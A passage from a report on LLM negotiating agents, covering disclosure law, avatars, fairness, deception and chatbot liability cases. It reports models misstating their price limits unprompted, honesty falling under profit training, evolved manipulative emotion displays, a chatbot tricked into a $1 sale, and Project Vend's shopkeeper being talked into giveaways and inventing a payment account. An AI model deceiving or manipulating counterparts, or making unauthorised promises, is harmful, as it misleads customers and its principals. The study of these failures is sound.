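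This suggests that a negotiating agent can disclose that it is a machine without doing much worse, provided its strategy engine is fair and can't be exploited. The antiques agent, which gave way whenever both sides wanted the last item, may be too much like the helpful agent that people were tempted to exploit. However, a prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison in negotiations over prices and contract terms.

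### Disclosure, concealment and the law

Anyone who runs such an agent has a motive to hide that it is a machine. In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, people who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they did towards a person, although they expected others to use ChatGPT often. Players also handed slightly more of their decisions to ChatGPT when nobody could see that they had done so (41% against 38%).

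Hiding that the agent is a machine may also be fairly easy. The 647 judges generally could not pick out ChatGPT's choices, but in most games they did better than chance once they read its written reasons, which sounded more technical than people's. This was the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models can write more like people.

In a price negotiation, any money a company gains by hiding that its negotiator is a machine comes from the other side. In the house sale with $10,000 to divide, a difference of about three percentage points is worth roughly $300. A buyer who gives that up because they believe a person will receive it has been misled, and disclosure costs the company only money it had no good claim to.

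Telling people they are negotiating with a machine does harm when their distrust reduces the two sides' total gain. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma earn 5 points each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. In a negotiation, the equivalent of cooperating is telling the other side what you care about most. A person who distrusts a machine may keep that to themselves, and then neither side finds the trade of spices for iron. Dvorak and colleagues argue that transparency needs to be backed by measures that give people reason to trust, such as rigorous independent testing. That seems better than concealment, which works only until people find out.

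Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has generally required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it applies to AI systems that are designed for a real two-way exchange and communicate directly with people. The notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. Providers outside the Union are covered too if people in the Union use the system's output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

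An agent that chats with customers clearly falls under this rule, while a form that only collects offers probably doesn't. The rule also doesn't cover an LLM that advises a human negotiator, who then writes to the other side, or two agents that bargain only with each other. This leaves a gap, because a person can copy an LLM's messages word for word without telling anyone.

There is an exception when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the partner is an AI. The European Commission wants this exception read narrowly, but its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A good communication layer makes the exception harder to use, because the more natural its messages are, the less obvious it is that a machine wrote them.

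Two related duties may apply to the same agent. Providers must mark generated text so that software can detect it, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2, 2026. Companies that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so this duty probably covers an agent that listens for anger in a customer's voice but not one that looks for it only in typed messages.

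### Giving the agent a face

Telling people that an agent is a machine does not settle how it should look and sound. In *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design* (Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch, 2024), 150 psychology students played a buyer seeking a refund for a basketball jersey. The buyer had expected a Kobe Bryant jersey but received a different one, and both buyer and seller had posted bad reviews. The two sides had to agree on the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Each student first divided 100 points among these issues according to how much they cared about each, and negotiating a result worth more points improved their chance of winning $20.

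GPT-4 played the seller as an end-to-end LLM agent. The researchers told it to be either professional or very angry, and they showed students either a plain chat box or an animated Black man who spoke the messages aloud with matching facial expressions. The setup led students to believe they were negotiating with another participant.

The angry tone made students feel much worse about the negotiation. Their overall subjective value on a seven-point scale was 4.34 with the angry seller and 5.54 with the professional one, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. They also got slightly worse deals from the angry seller (76.5 points against 81.7), though this difference could be due to chance.

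The figure had a smaller effect, and it went in opposite directions for women and men.

| | Women, text only | Women, figure | Men, text only | Men, figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the seller | 3.55 | 3.14 | 3.27 | 4.22 |
| Fairness of the process | 5.18 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 5.54 |
| Overall subjective value | 5.12 | 4.69 | 4.89 | 5.33 |

Women's overall scores were a little under half a standard deviation lower with the figure than in the plain chat, and men's were higher by a similar amount. Women also wrote more positive messages in the plain chat. They reported less joint problem-solving with the figure, while men reported more.

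However, women did not get worse deals. Neither points nor students' satisfaction with the terms showed a significant effect of this kind, though every student reached an agreement, which left less room for results to differ. The difference was in how students felt about the seller and the process, which can still matter to a company that wants the customer back.

Hale and colleagues are cautious about the cause because all students with a figure saw the same man, so the design can't separate the effect of his gender from the effect of having a body at all. His race and voice could also have played a part. Another possible explanation they mention is that women find an agent of unclear gender more cooperative, while men prefer one with a clear gender. They did not tell students outright whether the partner was a person or an AI, or measure what students believed. The sample included only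 about 56 men, or 28 for each version of the screen, and the three differences in the table overlap because the overall score includes the other two. Hale and colleagues plan to vary the figure's gender in a later study.

An earlier salary negotiation study by Johnson and colleagues (2021), which used menus and a still picture of a face, found little sign that the agent's gender affected results. There is also little evidence that a face increases trust. In a study by Sondern and colleagues (2025), cited by Fu and colleagues, people who imagined negotiating a job with an AI expected to trust it less than a human, and adding an avatar did not remove the difference. Wang and colleagues note that feminine features, such as long hair, have sometimes made people more cooperative with machines, but call this ethically questionable. Plain text seems the safer default for a company.

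### Whether the agent treats everyone alike

An agent could also write differently to different people, or concede more to some than to others. Hale and colleagues found that GPT-4's messages to women and to men were about equally positive. Their software only scores how positive the words are, so it would miss a seller that gave women weaker reasons or held out longer against them. But women and men earned similar numbers of points, which suggests that GPT-4 did not do much of either, at least in this dispute.

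The language of the prompt may matter more. Fu and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2026), who found that an LLM's opening offers and division of the surplus change with that language. If this carries over to deployed agents, two customers with the same budget could pay different prices because one writes in Hindi and the other in English.

The same message can also affect people differently. In consumer scenarios by Shen and Jin (2024; also described by Fu and colleagues), people moved their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm because they assumed its offers were better informed. This effect was strongest among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. The effect of anger also depends on a negotiator's cultural background, so an agent that uses the same tone with everybody may still produce unequal results.

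A separate strategy engine removes part of this problem. With the freight broker's formula, a carrier's name or grammar can't change the price. But an engine that uses an opponent model depends on how the communication layer interprets people's messages. If the language model more often misreads people writing in a second language, the engine will offer them worse trades, even though its rules are the same for everyone.

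A designer can test for this before release by writing the same message in several languages, under different names and with mistakes typical of language learners, then comparing what the communication layer passes to the engine. The replies need the same check, because the LLM could present the same price as final to one customer and as negotiable to another.

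## Can the agent's words manipulate or deceive people?

If an agent calls a price final while its strategy engine would still accept less, it is bluffing. People often bluff when they negotiate, so a bluff doesn't by itself show that an agent has done something wrong. Negotiators judge some verbal tactics much more harshly than others. In the examples below, an agent is selling the house from Heddaya and colleagues' experiment and will accept no less than $225,000.

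| What the agent does | Example | How negotiators usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds its limit | "I'd rather not say how low I'd go." | Normal, even expected |
| Bluffs about its limit | "I couldn't take less than $231,000." | Widely accepted, though some object |
| States a falsehood | "Another buyer offered $232,000 this morning." | Wrong, and possibly fraud |
| Displays an emotion to win a concession | "Honestly, I'm insulted by that offer." | Disputed, but tolerated more than false facts |

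The rules for American lawyers set a similar limit. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to the other side. The official comment adds that price estimates and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such statements. This leniency has an economic reason. Yang and Nyarko explain that both sides share the gains when a negotiator is open, but only the open negotiator risks being exploited. In theory, buyers therefore understate the most they would pay and sellers overstate the least they would accept. When everyone expects this, a seller who says "I couldn't take less than $231,000" misleads few people.

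Emotions are harder to judge. Fulmer, Barry and Long found in *Lying and Smiling* (2009) that people considered faking an emotion in a negotiation more acceptable than lying about facts. But an agent's anger is always a design choice, whereas a person's is often at least partly real. The antiques agent of Lin, Hale and Gratch started its tests "somewhat angry", whatever its limit was, because its designers wanted a reaction. Someone who inferred from that anger that the agent was close to walking away, as van Kleef's sellers did with their angry buyer, would have been wrong.

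### What a display of emotion earns

Most recent evidence on emotional displays comes from language models bargaining with each other. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform for this kind of bargaining. In one experiment, GPT-4 played both sides of three games: a swap of resources, a split of $100 over several rounds, and a sale. The first player was always an ordinary GPT-4. The second was also ordinary, or was told either to "fake being desperate" and beg, or to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing played 80 rounds of each game.

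Begging raised the second player's payoff by 20%, but insults were riskier. In the $100 game, the cunning player won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the instruction to be cunning, because some games ended with no deal and both sides got nothing.

These models made large concessions even when nobody begged. In another test, the seller had paid 40 units for an object that was worth 60 to the buyer. GPT-4 as the buyer got it for 41 on average, which left the seller almost no profit. Extra concessions from such soft opponents are weak evidence of what begging would achieve with a person.

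In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches for the emotions that get a buyer better results in a negotiation. A buyer's emotional plan consists mainly of a sequence of emotions, chosen from seven, and a table of probabilities for moving from one emotion to another. The program starts with random plans and tries each one in simulated negotiations. It then keeps the best plans, combines parts of successful ones and makes random changes to produce the next generation.

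A plan's score is essentially the buyer's percentage discount divided by the number of rounds of negotiation. For an item listed at $100, paying $80 after five rounds scores 0.20/5, or 0.04, while paying $70 after ten rounds scores 0.03. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores zero. Long and colleagues tested the plans on 20 sales from the Craigslist collection, with three models as buyers and sellers. In all nine pairings, buyers with evolved plans won larger discounts than buyers with a fixed emotion or no emotional instructions.

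The sellers were all language models without emotional instructions, so the result doesn't show how people would respond. The method is still a concern because its score doesn't penalise the agent for faking emotion or leaving the seller feeling cheated. A company could run the same search on its own customers and end up with manipulative messages that nobody there had decided to write.

In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), each of five language models haggled with a copy of itself over 350 real products. The buyer and the seller each had one of six emotional settings, which makes 36 combinations. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no sensible deal existed, which kept all the deal rates low. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it to give a rough measure of what each setting earned the buyer.

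| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Discount over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprised | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sad | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sellers cut their prices about three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry buyers still rejected the deal in 87% of negotiations. The emotion setting changed the model's decisions as well as its tone. The written instruction may have contributed to the rejections, since it told angry agents to resist requests for discounts, which makes sense only for a seller. However, a version that only named the emotion produced similar deal rates.

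In a hybrid agent, the strategy engine would accept the same price whatever the agent's tone, so an angry tone could not make the agent refuse a good offer. A designer therefore can't learn from the table what an angry tone alone would earn.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents that then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Warm agents reached more deals but kept less of the value in the deals they made, while dominant agents kept more. Happy buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* likewise closed the most deals but won smaller discounts than fearful ones.

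An agent prompted to be warm so that it closes more deals is also displaying an emotion chosen for its effect. Most people wouldn't object to a polite sales agent, but they might object to one that pretended to be fond of them to keep them from comparing prices elsewhere.

Any of these results would carry over to people only if people responded to displays of emotion much as a language model does, and believed them. A customer who knows that the seller is a program has little reason to think its anger reveals anything. The prompt would also have to change the agent's words without changing its offers, which none of the emotion prompts above guaranteed.

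The tests with people suggest modest gains from emotion. The angry GPT-4 seller in the jersey dispute mainly left students feeling worse. There is better evidence that people fall for false information about an agent's preferences. LyingAgent, which had only prewritten lines, used such information to beat every other entry in the 2018 league, where the agents negotiated with people.

### How honest language models are when they bargain

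LyingAgent's designers planned its deception, but language models also mislead when nobody tells them to. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of the same model haggled over cheap goods such as a bag of rice. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent each other a price and a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's price limit, while the other knew only the range its opponent's limit came from.

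GPT-5.2 then read each conversation, with both limits in view, and rated how truthful the informed side had been about its own limit.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright |
| 1 | Misleads with statements that are technically true |
| 2 | Withholds information without lying |
| 3 | Is open while still pursuing its own interest |
| 4 | Is fully helpful, even against its own interest |

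The informed side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 for the rice called $1.95 a "fair price". In another, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller misstated its cost twice, once by naming a lowest price about $1 above the real one. The uninformed sides were somewhat trusting, scoring between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale, where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them.

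These scores may be less bad by human standards than they look. They concern claims about an agent's own limit, the one subject on which people expect bluffing, and an experienced human haggler might also score about 1, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not rate any people for comparison. The ratings also depend on the judge. When another model, GLM 5.2, rated 11,760 of the negotiations again, it ranked the experiments in almost the same order but distinguished lying from misleading differently. The only human check was one of the researchers' review of 20 negotiations.

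Misleading the other side was not profitable. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit took 70% of the surplus, and a seller who didn't know the buyer's limit took 68%. In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed agents opened by asking for more than the other side could accept, and the informed agents settled for less than they could have got. To see how much the words mattered, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.2 without messages. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's hardly changed, so most of the effect came from the prices.

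Training for profit made the agents tougher and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that depended only on its share of the surplus and included nothing for deception. The trained buyer's honesty fell by about 0.35 points on the five-level scale, and the trained seller's fell by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

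The trained buyer also depended on its messages. Without them, its price advantage in one condition fell from 0.217 of the surplus to 0.012. Liu and colleagues had attributed their own trained buyer's gains to persuasion without testing it separately. This result makes their explanation more plausible. Without messages, the trained seller kept its high prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. Its messages seem to have kept buyers from giving up. These negotiations were all between copies of one small model, which may be easier to persuade than a person.

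At least one contest rewards deception. Baarslag (2026) announced in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* that agents in this year's Automated Negotiation League would earn credit for the agreement they reach and for how well they deceive the opponent. The league belongs to the same yearly competition as the Human-Agent League that LyingAgent won, but its agents play only each other. The contest therefore deceives no members of the public, and it could help researchers build opponent models that are harder to fool.

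Programs can also mislead without words. In Mell and Gratch's game, iron is worth 4 points a unit to the agent and spices only 1. An agent could open by demanding all the spices, let the person talk it out of them, and ask for the iron as compensation. Its messages might all be accurate, but its offers would give the false impression that it values spices highly.

### Truthful decisions, misleading words

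A separate communication layer removes one source of deception, because the language model no longer does the bargaining, but other sources remain. The engine typically gives the model only a move, such as "counter, 180 yuan". A bare price sounds abrupt, so the designer asks the model to make it persuasive, and the model has to come up with a reason itself.

FishBargain can give buyers a false reason to accept a price. It picks at random from seven "language skills", one of which is a warning that the item may sell out soon. If all seven are equally likely, a buyer who receives five messages written with these skills has a 54% chance of seeing the warning at least once, whether or not anyone else has asked about the item. Even if the price is exactly what the engine chose, the buyer may accept it because of a rival who might not exist.

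Stating a limit causes a similar problem. With a budget of $100 and ten turns, the OG-Narrator formula raises its offer by $5 a turn. Suppose the offer reaches $60 and the language model writes "that's the most I can pay". A person who says this may not have decided yet whether to go higher, but the program has already set its next offer at $65.

The layer can also mislead with true statements. Suppose the agent in Mell and Gratch's game proposes to keep all the gold, all the iron and three of the bananas, which would give it 41 points and the person 26. The message "I'm giving up all the spices for you" would be accurate, but it would make giving up something worth only 5 points to the agent sound like a sacrifice.

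Nobody seems to have measured how often a communication layer manipulates or deceives people. The closest evidence is the honesty scores in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where each message came with a separate price that a judge could compare it with. But the model that wrote those messages was also trying to win. A model that only has to phrase a counteroffer politely has less reason to mislead, so the scores probably understate how honest a hybrid agent would be.

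A designer might keep the engine's limit out of the language model's prompt so that the model can't reveal it, as several models did in the house sale. But without the limit, the model can't check whether "this is my best price" is true, so the program, which has the numbers, has to check it.

### Keeping the words honest

The most direct remedy is to let the language model make only claims that the engine has supplied. The engine could send a short list of facts with each offer, such as the item's condition, the delivery cost and the number of people who have asked about it. A second step would then check the draft and reject any claim that does not match a fact on the list. This step could allow the word "final" only if the engine has no higher offer to make.

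There is little evidence for such checks. Miceli-Barone and colleagues mention a 2022 system by Liao and colleagues, which combined a hand-coded detector of falsehoods with a training reward designed to suppress lying. A language model could detect falsehoods more flexibly. However, GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 differed in what they counted as a lie, although their results matched on which agents lied more. This suggests that such a judge is better suited to comparing versions of an agent before release than to blocking single messages.

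An honest agent might sell less. FishBargain's judges found the agent more persuasive with its full set of arguments than without them, and some of those arguments would fail a fact check. A fact check would also miss a misleading tone. To address that, a designer can make the tone follow the engine's position or keep it neutral.

Yang and Nyarko's neutral LLM interviewer, which improved people's agreements after they had signed them, gives people less reason to conceal information. Yang and Nyarko call it an information fiduciary, a trusted third party that learns confidential facts from each side and may not use them against the person who disclosed them.

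The experiment provides less evidence about deception. The proposals hardly ever changed the price, so a seller who had bluffed it up in the first round would have kept the gain. People could also mislead the interviewer, for example by exaggerating how much they cared about an extra term. Yang and Nyarko cite earlier theoretical work showing that a mediator does not by itself make self-interested parties more open, so the openness depends on the first deal being safe.

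Who runs the interviewer also matters. Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to the idea of information fiduciaries, arguing that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replied that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties. A marketplace that earned a commission on each sale would have a reason to prefer higher prices, whereas the interviewer in the experiment earned nothing from either side.

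An agent could also pretend to be neutral. People judge terms more favorably when they come from a neutral party than from the other side, and some studies find that people tell a machine more than a person, though others find no difference. A sales agent that introduces itself as an impartial adviser could benefit from both effects, so its designers should make it disclose whom it works for as well as that it is a machine.

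Lawyers already have to represent one side without lying to the other. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how they do this. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), which summarises the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. It also explored having the user sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the company was working on norms for negotiations between models, such as how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details come only from unnamed people who know the company's thinking.

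According to Colliander, Anthropic's report on Project Swap, its book-trading experiment, points out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The report similarly suggests that AI agents might need a certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These rules protect the client. The person on the other side needs something more like the ban on lawyers making false statements of fact, and a signed mandate would help that person only if it included such a ban.

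Such a rule might not hurt the client's results much. In Project Swap, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from switching to a stronger model. But an agent can be ruthless without lying, and these agents were bargaining with other agents over books that belonged to colleagues.

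Companies probably can't count on customers to spot a dishonest agent. In the earlier Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals and did not notice. A customer who never learns that the agent invented a rival buyer has no reason to complain, so the company running the agent has to check the agent's messages against the engine's records.

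## What happens when the agent promises too much or is talked into a bad deal?

A careless message can harm the company that sent it, though misleading messages usually harm the person who receives them. Customers act on what they read and never see the strategy engine's decision. If the message promises more than that decision allows, the company may have to keep the promise or pay for the consequences.

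Suppose a shop's agent is selling a table, and the engine has set the price at $450 plus $40 for delivery, with no returns. The communication layer can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Mistake | Example | What the customer now expects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "I can do $405." | $45 off |
| Invented term | "It's $450, and you can return it if it doesn't fit." | A right to return the table |
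| Discount implied by politeness | "I'm sure we can sort something out on delivery." | Cheaper or free delivery |
| Missed condition | Answering "I'll take it if it comes by Friday" with "Great, it's yours!" | Delivery by Friday |

The first three happen when the model puts the engine's decision into words. The fourth happens earlier, when the model reads the customer's message, labels it an acceptance and drops the condition.

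### Two chatbots that promised too much

In a case reported in June 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his BMW X3, which needed major repairs. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. He asked for C$28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, and added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30".

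A salesperson then phoned to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot, that the offer was a mistake, and that the dealer would pay $20,000. The dealer honoured the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

The sales manager told CBC that Quinn's job was only to pass on offers made by people. An employee's miscommunication had led it to treat the loan balance as an offer. The number in Quinn's message therefore matched the one it had, so no check on the wording would have caught the error. But in its reply about the $28,500, Quinn called the amount reasonable and talked about locking it in, which a chatbot that only passes on offers had no basis for doing.

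The dealer may not have had to pay. In *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, the UCDA, Ontario's association of used car dealers and not a neutral party, argues that no contract existed because Giacomelli had made a counteroffer, which in law rejects the original offer, and the dealer withdrew that offer before he could accept it. On this view, a customer who haggles over a chatbot's generous offer loses the right to accept it.

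In the other case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduced fare within days and got no refund.

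In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

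In this ruling, Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means that a careless statement misled someone who reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, so the ruling is narrower than Jalopnik suggests in treating it as a sign that Canadian companies must keep their chatbots' promises.

A contract would entitle someone in Giacomelli's position to the full $27,162.79 from the dealer, but a misrepresentation claim would require him to show a loss. If he had turned down $24,000 from another buyer because of Quinn's message, he would be about $4,000 worse off than without it. If he had done nothing before the phone call, he might have no claim at all. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so Ontario's courts do not have to follow it.

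### When an automated offer binds its owner

Canadian and American law has long accepted that a program can make a contract. Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* allows contracts between a program and a person, or between two programs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the Massachusetts version, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or reviewed the terms. A company therefore can't escape a deal simply because no employee saw it.

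Under the Ontario act, a company also can't enforce a deal if a person made a serious error while dealing with its program and the program gave them no chance to correct it, provided the person reports the error promptly and doesn't keep the benefit. That section gives the company no similar protection when its program makes the mistake.

People who use their own agents also risk being held to deals they didn't want. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) examines whether a deal binds a user whose shopping agent exceeded its instructions, for example by ordering far more self-heating mugs than the user wanted.

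The clearest proposal for handling unexpected offers is the Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025). It treats an automated action as the action of whoever uses the system, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article prevents the other side from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The Model Law binds nobody until a country adopts it.

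Jalopnik describes a Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1 after a user tricked it. The user must have known that the dealer did not expect such a deal, so the exception would apply. Giacomelli's case is much less clear, since a dealer might plausibly offer to pay off a customer's loan.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells firms in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. Firms that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

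In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled differently in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user the wrong address for a university campus, then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the address was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the chatbot's provider because, as City News Service reports, an AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG notes that the judgment is final.

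The case was unusual because it involved a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had asked to make deals. By contrast, a company that uses an agent to sell things wants the agent's offers to be binding, and it would be odd to make an exception only for the bad ones.

### Haggling with an LLM that had no limit

In these cases the customers took the chatbot at its word or asked for a little more. Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023), in *Negotiating with LLMs*, studied what happens when people push harder. At a public event in central Europe, visitors tried to buy a used car from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for as little as possible. They knew that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000. The prompt told the model to open at $45,000, "negotiate hard" and agree on a fair price, but set no minimum.

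Schneider and colleagues collected 41 negotiations, about a quarter of them by two people working together. About 60% ended in a deal. The average price was around $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. Most got the price below $30,000, the middle of the range, and about one in ten got it below $10,000. One person got the car for nothing. In a pre-test, another person got a deal in which the seller owed them money.

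Some of these people tried to replace the model's instructions with their own, but most tactics that worked were closer to ordinary bargaining. The model had no facts about the car, so it made up a brand and a year, and it had no way to reject defects that buyers made up. It also tended to give in when a buyer repeated a complaint or accused it of a mistake it hadn't made. One buyer typed only numbers, bidding $9,000, then $20,000, then $15,000. The model lowered its price to $40,000, then $35,000, then $30,000, even though the last bid was lower than the one before.

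The link between how people wrote and what they paid is unclear. Schneider and colleagues write that people who used fewer words per message got better prices. However, message length and closing a deal both have negative coefficients in their regression, and they interpret the first as raising the price and the second as lowering it, so at least one interpretation must be wrong. Either way, the evidence is weak, because the regression has seven variables and only 41 negotiations. The spread in prices is better supported, and Schneider and colleagues worry that it reflects how well people know how to handle an LLM. But they had no comparison group bargaining with a human seller, so the spread may instead reflect general haggling skill.

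The model also lost sales through its own mistakes. In one negotiation, it raised its price from $42,000 to $43,500. When the buyer objected that this made no sense, the model took the remark as a wish to stop and politely ended the talks.

Newer models seem much better at keeping to a set limit. Liu and colleagues tested buyers against a seller that begged for a quick deal. Qwen3-30B went over its budget in 7.8% of negotiations before training and in 0.2% afterwards. GPT-5.4 never went over, and it won 42% of the surplus in its deals, about the same as against an ordinary seller, so begging gained the seller very little. The test had no human participants, though, and real customers can be more inventive than a model following a script and can come back the next day.

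### A shopkeeper that couldn't say no

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, starting in early 2025. The model was an end-to-end agent that chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat system. Anthropic's staff had months to try to talk it into bad deals.

Employees talked the shopkeeper into giving out discount codes, and it then let other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes,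 but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase, when the company used newer models, showed the shopkeeper what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes.

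Adding an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of giveaways halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop more than a discount would have. Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and was lenient in the same ways. Anthropic suspects the problem comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers like friends.

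Many of the customers were playing around, and staff at an AI company probably know better than most people how to mislead a model. Ordinary customers would be less persistent, but a shop on the open internet would have many more of them.

### Checking messages before they go out

A designer can keep the language model from making up numbers by having a program insert them. The model drafts "I can do" followed by a placeholder, and the program fills in $450. Project Vend's shopkeeper could not have invented a payment account if a program had supplied the account details. But this method would not have helped BMW Toronto, where the mistake was in the data. It also doesn't stop the model from inventing terms that contain no number, such as a promise to take the table back.

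This approach causes problems when customers discuss money in a way the designer didn't plan for. If someone asks what $450 comes to over six months, the program has to calculate $75 a month and pass it to the agent, or the agent has to avoid the question. The program must also block amounts written as words, such as "half price".

Another approach is to take binding offers out of the conversation. *LLM-X* (2026) is a design for an exchange where people's personal agents deal with each other. The agents send offers and acceptances as structured data, and a gateway checks their format before delivering them. A shop could do something similar for human customers by showing the current offer in a box next to the chat and stating that only the offer in the box is binding.

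This would make it harder to argue that a stray sentence was an offer. It would help less against a claim like Moffatt's, because Air Canada had also linked to the correct rule and still lost. It would also bring back part of the menu that the language model was supposed to replace.

The next protection is to compare each draft with what the engine decided. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes a program that checks every message between two agents. It sends back any message that breaks a firm rule, such as an offer that refers to a deadline that has already passed. It marks but lets through messages that look like blunders, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, so a designer can count them without interrupting the talks.

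Those messages follow a fixed format, so a program can check them exactly. Checking free text takes a second language model, and that model will make mistakes too. Suppose 1% of an agent's messages contain a promise the engine didn't authorise. A checker that catches 95% of them and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones would do this to 10,000 messages:

| | Stopped | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an unauthorised promise | 95 | 5 |
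| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 |

A checker strict enough to stop "I'm sure we can sort something out on delivery" will also stop many ordinary friendly messages. About two thirds of the messages it stops would be fine. Each one needs rewriting, which takes a few seconds and probably makes the agent sound blander.

The best way to catch the missed condition is to confirm the terms before accepting, as the antiques agent does. If the agent replies "So that's $450 plus $40 for delivery, with no fixed date. Is that right?", the customer who needs the table by Friday will object. Confirming also helps the company under the Ontario act, because it gives the person a chance to correct an error.

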